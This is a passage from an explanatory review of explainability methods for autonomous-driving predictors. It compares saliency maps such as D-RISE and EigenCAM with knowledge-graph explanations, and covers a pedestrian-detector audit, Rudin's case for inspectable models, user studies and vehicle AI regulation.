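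Even in a linear formula, which input is more important can depend on how the inputs are changed. Suppose S = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers S by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ is more important by this test. But shifting x₁ by 0.5 changes S by 1.5, while the same shift in x₂ changes it by only 0.5, so x₁ is more important by this test. Picard and colleagues prove that for such linear models, replacing inputs with zero favours integrated gradients and RISE, while adding noise favours plain gradients.

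Zhang and McMillan found another weakness by building maps that directly maximise the insertion score. These maps had the best scores, but about 80% of the score remained when Zhang and McMillan disabled the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. The few visible pixels had produced the same answer by a different route through the network. A good score therefore shows that certain pixels can produce the output, but not that they produced the original prediction.

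### An audit of a pedestrian detector

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) uses the deletion test to check whether explanations of a detector's output are equally faithful on PIE and JAAD, two of the datasets used for crossing prediction. The detector is YOLOv8s, trained on general photographs and used without further training.

Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each dataset, of which the detector found 4,386 in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD. Florez-Zela then divided the detected pedestrians into thirds by confidence and drew 100 from each third, for 300 per dataset. A region three times the width and height of each pedestrian's box was cut out and mapped with both D-RISE and EigenCAM. D-RISE used 2,000 random masks and five repetitions. EigenCAM needs only one run of the detector, because it extracts the strongest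 overall pattern of activation in one layer, regardless of which object caused it.

The deletion test blacked out pixels in 25 steps. The limit was half of the region according to the text, but 30% according to the table of settings. Either is more than enough to remove the pedestrian, whose box fills about a ninth of the region. The response was the product of IoU and confidence, as in D-RISE. The next table gives the results for D-RISE, where "starting response" is the response before any deletion.

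| Confidence | PIE: deletion score | PIE: starting response | JAAD: deletion score | JAAD: starting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.083 | 0.338 | 0.039 | 0.229 |
| Middle | 0.125 | 0.577 | 0.063 | 0.434 |
| High | 0.200 | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.742 |

The detector's most confident detections appear to have the least faithful explanations, largely because the deletion score depends on the starting response. A deletion curve that starts at 0.8 has four times the area of one of the same shape that starts at 0.2. The score and the starting response had a rank correlation of 0.76 overall, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.70 in PIE. Dividing each average score by the average starting response gives 0.25, 0.22 and 0.27 for PIE and 0.17, 0.15 and 0.22 for JAAD, which removes most of the rise with confidence but not the difference between the datasets.

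For the main result, Florez-Zela compared PIE and JAAD cases with similar starting responses rather than dividing by the starting response, which is unstable when that response is close to zero. A positive gap means explanations were less faithful on PIE.

| Starting response | Cases, PIE / JAAD | D-RISE gap | 95% interval | EigenCAM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 30 / 76 | 0.005 | −0.004 to 0.015 | 0.022 |
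| 0.2–0.4 | 47 / 40 | 0.034 | 0.013 to 0.055 | −0.003 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 69 / 61 | 0.043 | 0.023 to 0.063 | 0.040 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 122 / 81 | 0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 | 0.061 |
| 0.8–1 | 32 / 42 | 0.011 | −0.013 to 0.034 | −0.008 |

For D-RISE, the three middle gaps are roughly 7% to 11% of the starting response and are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the EigenCAM gaps is significant, but its results vary so much that a gap of similar size could easily exist. The audit doesn't establish why PIE is worse. Pedestrian size, lighting and people partly hidden behind objects could all contribute, and the groups were too small to separate their effects.

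D-RISE had a much better average score than EigenCAM (0.112 compared with 0.350, where lower is better). This is expected, because D-RISE builds its map by blacking out parts of the region and measuring the same response that the deletion test measures. Picard and colleagues' results suggest that this similarity to the test gives a method an advantage. The audit didn't include a randomly ordered map for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether EigenCAM's map is better than chance.

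A deletion score from one dataset may not hold on another, and comparing scores between confident and unconfident detections is misleading. The audit covers only one detector and the pedestrians it found. About 27% of the sampled pedestrians in PIE and 21% in JAAD had no matching detection and therefore no map, although an investigator would most want to understand these missed pedestrians.

Most importantly, YOLOv8s detects people but does not predict whether they will cross, so its saliency maps explain only the detection. Someone waiting at the curb and someone stepping off it could have identical maps, and both could be perfectly faithful to the model.

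### When the map lights up the head

Suppose a neural network predicts from video that a pedestrian at the curb will cross, and the saliency map highlights the pedestrian's head. The network may have used the averted gaze or the direction the head faces, which is left. It may only have used the head to recognise that a person is there, or used its height in the image to estimate the person's distance. All these cues come from the same pixels, so a map of locations can't show which one the network used.

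Even a more faithful saliency map wouldn't show which property of a region affected the prediction. If D-RISE covers a pedestrian's head, it removes the gaze, the head's direction and the evidence that a person is there all at once. A gradient shows that changing these pixels would change the score, but not whether that change would correspond to a turned head or a different hat.

A saliency map may not show which forecast it explains. If the network outputs one probability of crossing, p, the probability of not crossing is 1 − p, and their gradients differ only in sign. Many saliency maps show only the gradient's absolute values, so the maps for "will cross" and "won't cross" would be identical.

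Shapley values could distinguish the effect of gaze from that of direction if the network received each as a separate input. The crossing predictors that Azarmi and colleagues tested receive body joints instead, so shuffling the pose changes gaze and direction together.

An engineer could test whether gaze mattered by editing the video so that the head turns towards the car while the body stays the same. Suppose the predicted probability of crossing is 0.75 for the original video, 0.73 with the head turned and 0.40 with the head blurred out. The prediction then depended on a visible head but hardly on gaze. Edited video can look unnatural too, so it would be worth repeating the test on real recordings of people just before and after they glance at the car. The saliency map is useful because it identifies the head as the first thing to edit. If it had highlighted a parked van instead, the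 engineer would have had good reason to suspect a fault.

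## Graph explanations and saliency maps compared

An engineer who reads the fact "not looking" in a graph doesn't have to guess what the predictor inferred from the pedestrian's head. But the graph doesn't show why the pose network produced that fact. A saliency map shows which pixels influenced the prediction, but the engineer has to guess how the network used them.

### The argument for inspectable models

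Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when mistakes can cause serious harm, developers should build a model people can understand instead of explaining one they can't. Most of the paper's examples come from courts and hospitals, so each step of the argument is worth checking again for driving.

One premise is that readable models need not be less accurate. Rudin holds that when data come as structured, meaningful features, simple models usually do about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the main gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. For lane changes, highD supplies such features, including speeds and distances, and a plain decision tree did nearly as well as the graph predictor up to three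 seconds ahead. TheKG premise applies less well to pedestrians because their features have to be extracted from video, where Rudin agrees that deep learning has a large advantage. The premise also doesn't support knowledge graphs in particular, because a decision tree or a table of 20 numbers is at least as readable.

Rudin's next premise is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model perfectly, one could keep the explanation and discard the model. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. A second program might imitate its outputs using race, which is correlated with both, and so misrepresent how the model reaches its predictions. This argument applies to explanations that imitate the model, which a saliency map doesn't do. The statement "The probability falls from 0.75 to 0.40 when the head is blurred" can be exactly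 true of a network, though incomplete. The mistake is to read it as "the network has noticed that the pedestrian isn't looking".

A separate premise of the argument, that explanations are incomplete, does count strongly against saliency maps. Rudin shows an image classifier's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that look essentially the same, although they are supposed to support different answers. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which hides the problem. A pedestrian predictor's maps for "will cross" and "won't cross" can be just as alike.

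Rudin also argues that people need to combine a model's output with information it doesn't have. Suppose an engineer knows that school has just ended, and that this doubles the odds of crossing whatever the five facts are. For the pedestrian at the curb, the ratio would rise from 3 to 6 and the probability from 0.75 to 0.86. With a network that takes in the whole video, the engineer couldn't tell whether it had already counted the schoolbags. With the graph predictor it is obvious that it hadn't. (The adjustment makes sense only if 0.75 is a real probability, which nobody has shown for the Alcalá scores.)

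The last premise is that complicated systems are more prone to error. COMPAS, a model that US courts use to predict reoffending, has more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. The same arithmetic applies to the Alcalá graph predictor. If each of its five facts were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, 23% of descriptions would contain at least one wrong fact. Only the predictor's last stage meets Rudin's standard, because its inputs come from neural networks rather than from records such as a person's age and number of arrests, which Rudin's preferred models use.

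Choosing the features also takes work. Rudin concedes that readable models require effort and expertise, but argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed decision. Melo Castillo and colleagues chose their six features by going through road scenes from the driver's and the pedestrian's points of view. That seems a sensible way to find the common factors, but it can't produce a complete list because, unlike in a court, where the relevant facts can be decided in advance, something nobody thought of can always happen on a street.

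The argument is convincing for the step from facts to forecast, where a readable model has few drawbacks. It is much less useful as a guide to the step from video to facts.

### What each can answer

The table compares the Alcalá pedestrian predictor with a neural network that forecasts crossing directly from video.

| | Graph predictor | Saliency map of a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Part explained | from facts to forecast | from pixels to forecast |
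| Units | named facts | image regions |
| Faithfulness | the terms are steps in the calculation | varies by method, network and dataset |
| "Why not the other outcome?" | compare each fact's scores for both outcomes | the maps may look the same |
| "What if?" | change a fact and recompute | edit the video and rerun the network |
| Things outside the vocabulary | no effect on the forecast, never shown | may be highlighted, without a name |
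| Existing end-to-end model | needs a new predictor | works on the model as it is |
| Computing cost | 17 scores or a table lookup | from one backward pass to thousands of runs |

The first row affects the comparison in all the others. The graph's explanation looks more exact partly because it leaves out the pose and road networks that process the pixels. An explanation that started from the pixels would also need saliency maps, or something like them, for those networks.

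D-RISE takes far longer to produce an explanation than the graph does. In the audit by Florez-Zela, it took 10,000 runs of the detector for each pedestrian, which would take 100 seconds at an assumed 10 milliseconds per run. Florez-Zela therefore recommends D-RISE for offline or periodic audits. The graph's terms are available as soon as the forecast is, though the car has to run several perception networks to get the facts.

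A company is unlikely to replace a working neural planner with a table of 20 numbers, but it may be able to add named concepts to the planner it has. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) did this in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their original planner generated several possible paths and scored each for how human it looked. They replaced the last scoring layer with two new ones and froze the rest of the network. The first new layer estimates concepts such as "Close to cyclist" and "Approaching stopped vehicle", and the second scores the path from those estimates alone. In simulation, every measure of driving changed by less than 1%.

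This system, called CW-Net, has no knowledge graph, but its explanations resemble the Alcalá terms because the named values are part of the calculation. However, the concepts it detects often don't match what is on the street. On held-out data, they had an average precision of 23% and a recall of 77%, so roughly three out of four detections were false. The concept values are also continuous numbers that the second layer uses to reproduce the old planner's choices, so they may carry information that their names don't describe.

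### A misread gaze

If the pose network misplaces the nose and eyes of the pedestrian at the curb, the software may record NotLooking even though the pedestrian is looking straight at the car.

Anyone who compares the graph explanation with the video can find this error and work out whether it changed the forecast. With the invented scores used earlier, correcting the gaze raises the probability of crossing from 0.75 to 0.83, so the forecast is "cross" either way. But motion and body direction depend on the same pose, so they may be wrong too. If the person was also standing still, the corrected probability would be only 0.52. An engineer who finds one wrong fact from the pose should check the other two before deciding that the error was harmless.

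A saliency map of an end-to-end network would probably highlight the head whether or not the network had estimated gaze correctly. The network may not even compute a value for gaze, so there may be no gaze error to find. A saliency map of the pose network is more useful. If it shows that the estimated position of the left eye is based on the brim of a hat, the engineer has found the cause of the error. Even with a pose network, the engineer should first draw the estimated nose and eyes on the frame, which takes less work than any saliency map and is easier to understand.

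### A ball in the road

Now a ball rolls out between two parked cars. A human driver would brake because a child may follow.

The Alcalá pedestrian ontology has no node for a ball. If no pedestrian is visible, the predictor makes no forecast to explain. If our pedestrian is standing nearby, the five facts about them are the same with or without the ball, and so are the forecast and its explanation. The explanation is faithful but does not show that anything is missing. An engineer can find the omission in the ontology's full list of types and establish that no ball will ever affect a forecast, a guarantee that a saliency map cannot provide.

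Unlike a graph explanation, a saliency map can highlight objects that no one defined in advance. If an end-to-end network has learned to react to balls, for example, the map may highlight a ball in the video. An engineer can then erase the ball and see whether the forecast changes. If the map doesn't highlight the ball, the network may have ignored it, or the method may have missed its effect. A network trained on a few hundred clips has probably seen too few balls to learn anything about them.

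CW-Net had a related problem on a closed course. The car stopped safely for a cyclist in every test, but the probability of "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider, but separate safety rules had stopped the car. The problem showed up as a low probability only because "cyclist" was on the list of concepts, so a similar problem with balls would not have shown up this way if the list had no concept for a ball.

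Adding the ball to a graph would require a detector, a relation to the road and enough recordings to learn what tends to follow a ball. When Melo and colleagues extended their method to hidden pedestrians, they built a new ontology that linked the road scene to its surroundings, zebra crossing, vehicles and each pedestrian's level of concealment.

### A predictor that relies on scenery

If many crossings in the training videos happened in front of the same green awning, a neural network might learn to predict "cross" whenever the awning appears. It could then score well on test clips from that street and fail elsewhere.

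Saliency maps are most useful here. A map that highlights the awning but not the pedestrian is an obvious warning, and blurring the awning would confirm the problem. Rudin describes a similar case in medicine, where a network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which identified the type of machine. Although Rudin opposes post-hoc explanations, she concedes that even one of these would have revealed the problem.

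The graph predictor's final calculation can't use the awning, because the graph has no fact for it, but the awning could still affect the predictor's perception networks. If the network that detects road marked the pavement under the awning as road, the graph would contain NearFromCurb without recording why. The explanation would list closeness to the curb as the main factor, and only someone who looked at the video would see that the pedestrian was several metres from the curb.

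A saliency map can miss shortcuts too, if they aren't in the image. A heat map of the street would not show that the crossing predictors relied on the car's own speed, but a list of named inputs with their contributions would.

### Using both on one forecast

Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, put symbolic explanations and saliency maps in separate chapters of their survey. An engineer could still use them on the same forecast:

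1. Recompute the forecast with each fact changed, to find the facts it depends on. For our pedestrian these are closeness to the curb and walking.
2. Check those facts against the video.
3. If one is wrong, make a saliency map for the network that produced it, using the output that led to the error. For the curb, this would be the road network's output for the strip of ground beside the pedestrian's feet.
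4. Edit the highlighted region and rerun everything, to see whether the fact and the forecast change.

This order saves a lot of computing. The slow audit is worth running if the location should have been "middle distance", because the probability of crossing then drops to 0.43 and the forecast changes. The audit can wait if only the gaze was misread.

Such an audit would have helped in the CW-Net tests. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. This was wrong, because the car stopped in the same place after the group removed the cone. The display showed a peak in "Approaching stopped vehicle" just before each stop, although there was no vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it detects a concept. A saliency map for "Approaching stopped vehicle" would have been the natural next step, but it would have to score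 objects instead of pixels because this planner takes in a list of detected objects.

A program can also examine saliency maps. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used them as input for predicting when a driving model would fail, and its preliminary results were better than those of an earlier method. This approach could flag suspicious frames for step 1, but the alarms would come from a second network and would also need explaining.

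Florez-Zela also advises validating saliency maps in each operating domain before using them for debugging or monitoring.

### Do explanations help people notice errors?

None of the experiments below showed people both a graph explanation and a saliency map for the same forecast. The closest experiment is in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025). Thirty people directed a simulated car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a turn and justified it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong.

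People accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations with sentences than with highlighted images, and they liked sentences best. Decision trees took longer to read, but people were less likely to make several mistakes in a row with them. People did not reliably do best with the format they preferred.

The experiment tests how easy each format is to read, given that the content is informative. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, planted a clue in the bad ones, such as a mention of the weather, and taught people to look for it. A real language model that justifies a wrong forecast doesn't include such a clue. People may have done better with words than with pictures because a word in a sentence is easier to spot than a symbol in a picture.

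In a second study with 60 people, the software chose the format for each person. People accepted more bad advice when the software used only their stated preferences than when it also considered their mistakes. Using both did no better than always using sentences.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, had 231 people online predict what a simulated car on a motorway would do next, before and after seeing an explanation of its driving rules. Everyone got the same rules, as a decision tree, a computer program or one of two kinds of text, one of which was reworded. People got roughly one more prediction right out of four with the tree than with text, yet they rated the reworded text as more useful. The predictions of people with little computer science experience, however, improved more with the reworded text than with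 the tree. The format made no detectable difference to trust.

Kenny and colleagues tested explanations from a real planner. They showed 120 people online what had happened in the three road situations, along with the driver's mistaken first guess. One group saw CW-Net's explanation and the other saw a generic one. Average agreement with the wrong guess was 3.37 in the first group and 5.46 in the second. This large difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because CW-Net's explanation pointed to a different cause and people mostly had to believe it to reject the guess. The study didn't ask them to predict when the car would next stop for no reason. The road tests provide better evidence. After seeing the low reading, the driver began the cyclist tests at lower speeds, which was the right response to a real fault, but this was only one experienced driver.

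In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) took 39 people as passengers on three virtual-reality drives with spoken explanations. Some explanations used vague words like "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any mistakes. More specific explanations revealed mistakes, for example by calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The passengers rated each drive on a seven-point scale.

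| Explanations | Wrong ones | Felt safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The paper's summary suggests that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the scores for the first two drives are almost equal. Only the many errors had a clear effect. The car drove correctly throughout, so the explanations didn't reveal any danger on that drive. Still, a passenger has good reason to worry about a car that misclassifies half of what it describes, and an engineer would want to hear all 12 mistakes.

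*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024) reports the same tendency in a simulated driving study with 232 people. Participants rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. Wrong explanations can therefore lower trust, sometimes unfairly, which gives a manufacturer a reason to prefer explanations that sound right.

A direct comparison is possible because D-RISE needs only inputs and outputs. Researchers could treat the whole Alcalá system as one unit, cover parts of the video, and record how the final probability of crossing changes. This would give them a saliency map and a list of terms for the same forecast. Four groups of engineers could then watch the video with the map, with the terms, with both, or with neither, and judge whether the forecast was wrong and where the fault lay. The test should include planted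 errors of all three kinds described above, because the result would depend heavily on the mix of errors.

### What standards and law ask for

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are built around a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

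GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the two UN texts, lists the manufacturer's main duties: manage safety systematically, test the system in simulation and on tracks and roads, document the safety case, and monitor vehicles after release. According to a March 2026 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. The summary lists no duty to explain individual forecasts. Explanations could still serve as evidence, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance on evidence that the UN group has been drafting.

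ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its abilities fall short, as in the ball example. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, sets out properties of AI systems that can support a claim that there is no unreasonable risk. It doesn't cover specific AI methods in detail, so a manufacturer has to make its own case for a graph or a saliency map.

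The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle-approval rules, so its transparency duties don't apply directly to a crossing predictor. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Rudin points out that when this law requires an explanation, it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful. A fluent paragraph from GPT-4 might therefore meet the requirement without helping an investigator.

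The graph predictor is most useful to a safety case because someone can check its forecast for every possible input. A program could run all 600 pedestrian descriptions through the version without rules and list any in which a person running near the curb is forecast to stay put. The lane-change predictor with 12 features has 885,735 combinations, which a computer could still check easily. Manzour and colleagues argue that traceability from input to output makes their design suitable for safety-critical uses. A complete check would give that claim some support, although it would not show whether the facts were right.

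Saliency maps could supply evidence about the perception networks, but only from samples. If 5 of 300 maps highlight an awning, that proves there is a problem worth fixing, but finding no such maps is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because the method may have missed it or the sample may not have included the right street.

For monitoring after release, a car could log its facts and their terms for every forecast with almost no overhead. Crash investigators could then see the predictor's input, as they could in Tempe, and also how much each fact contributed to the forecast. They would also need the video to check the facts and to make saliency maps later.

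Rudin suggests going further than any of these by requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate a readable one is on the same task. For crossing prediction, a company would publish its network's accuracy alongside that of a 20-number table, tested on the same pedestrians.
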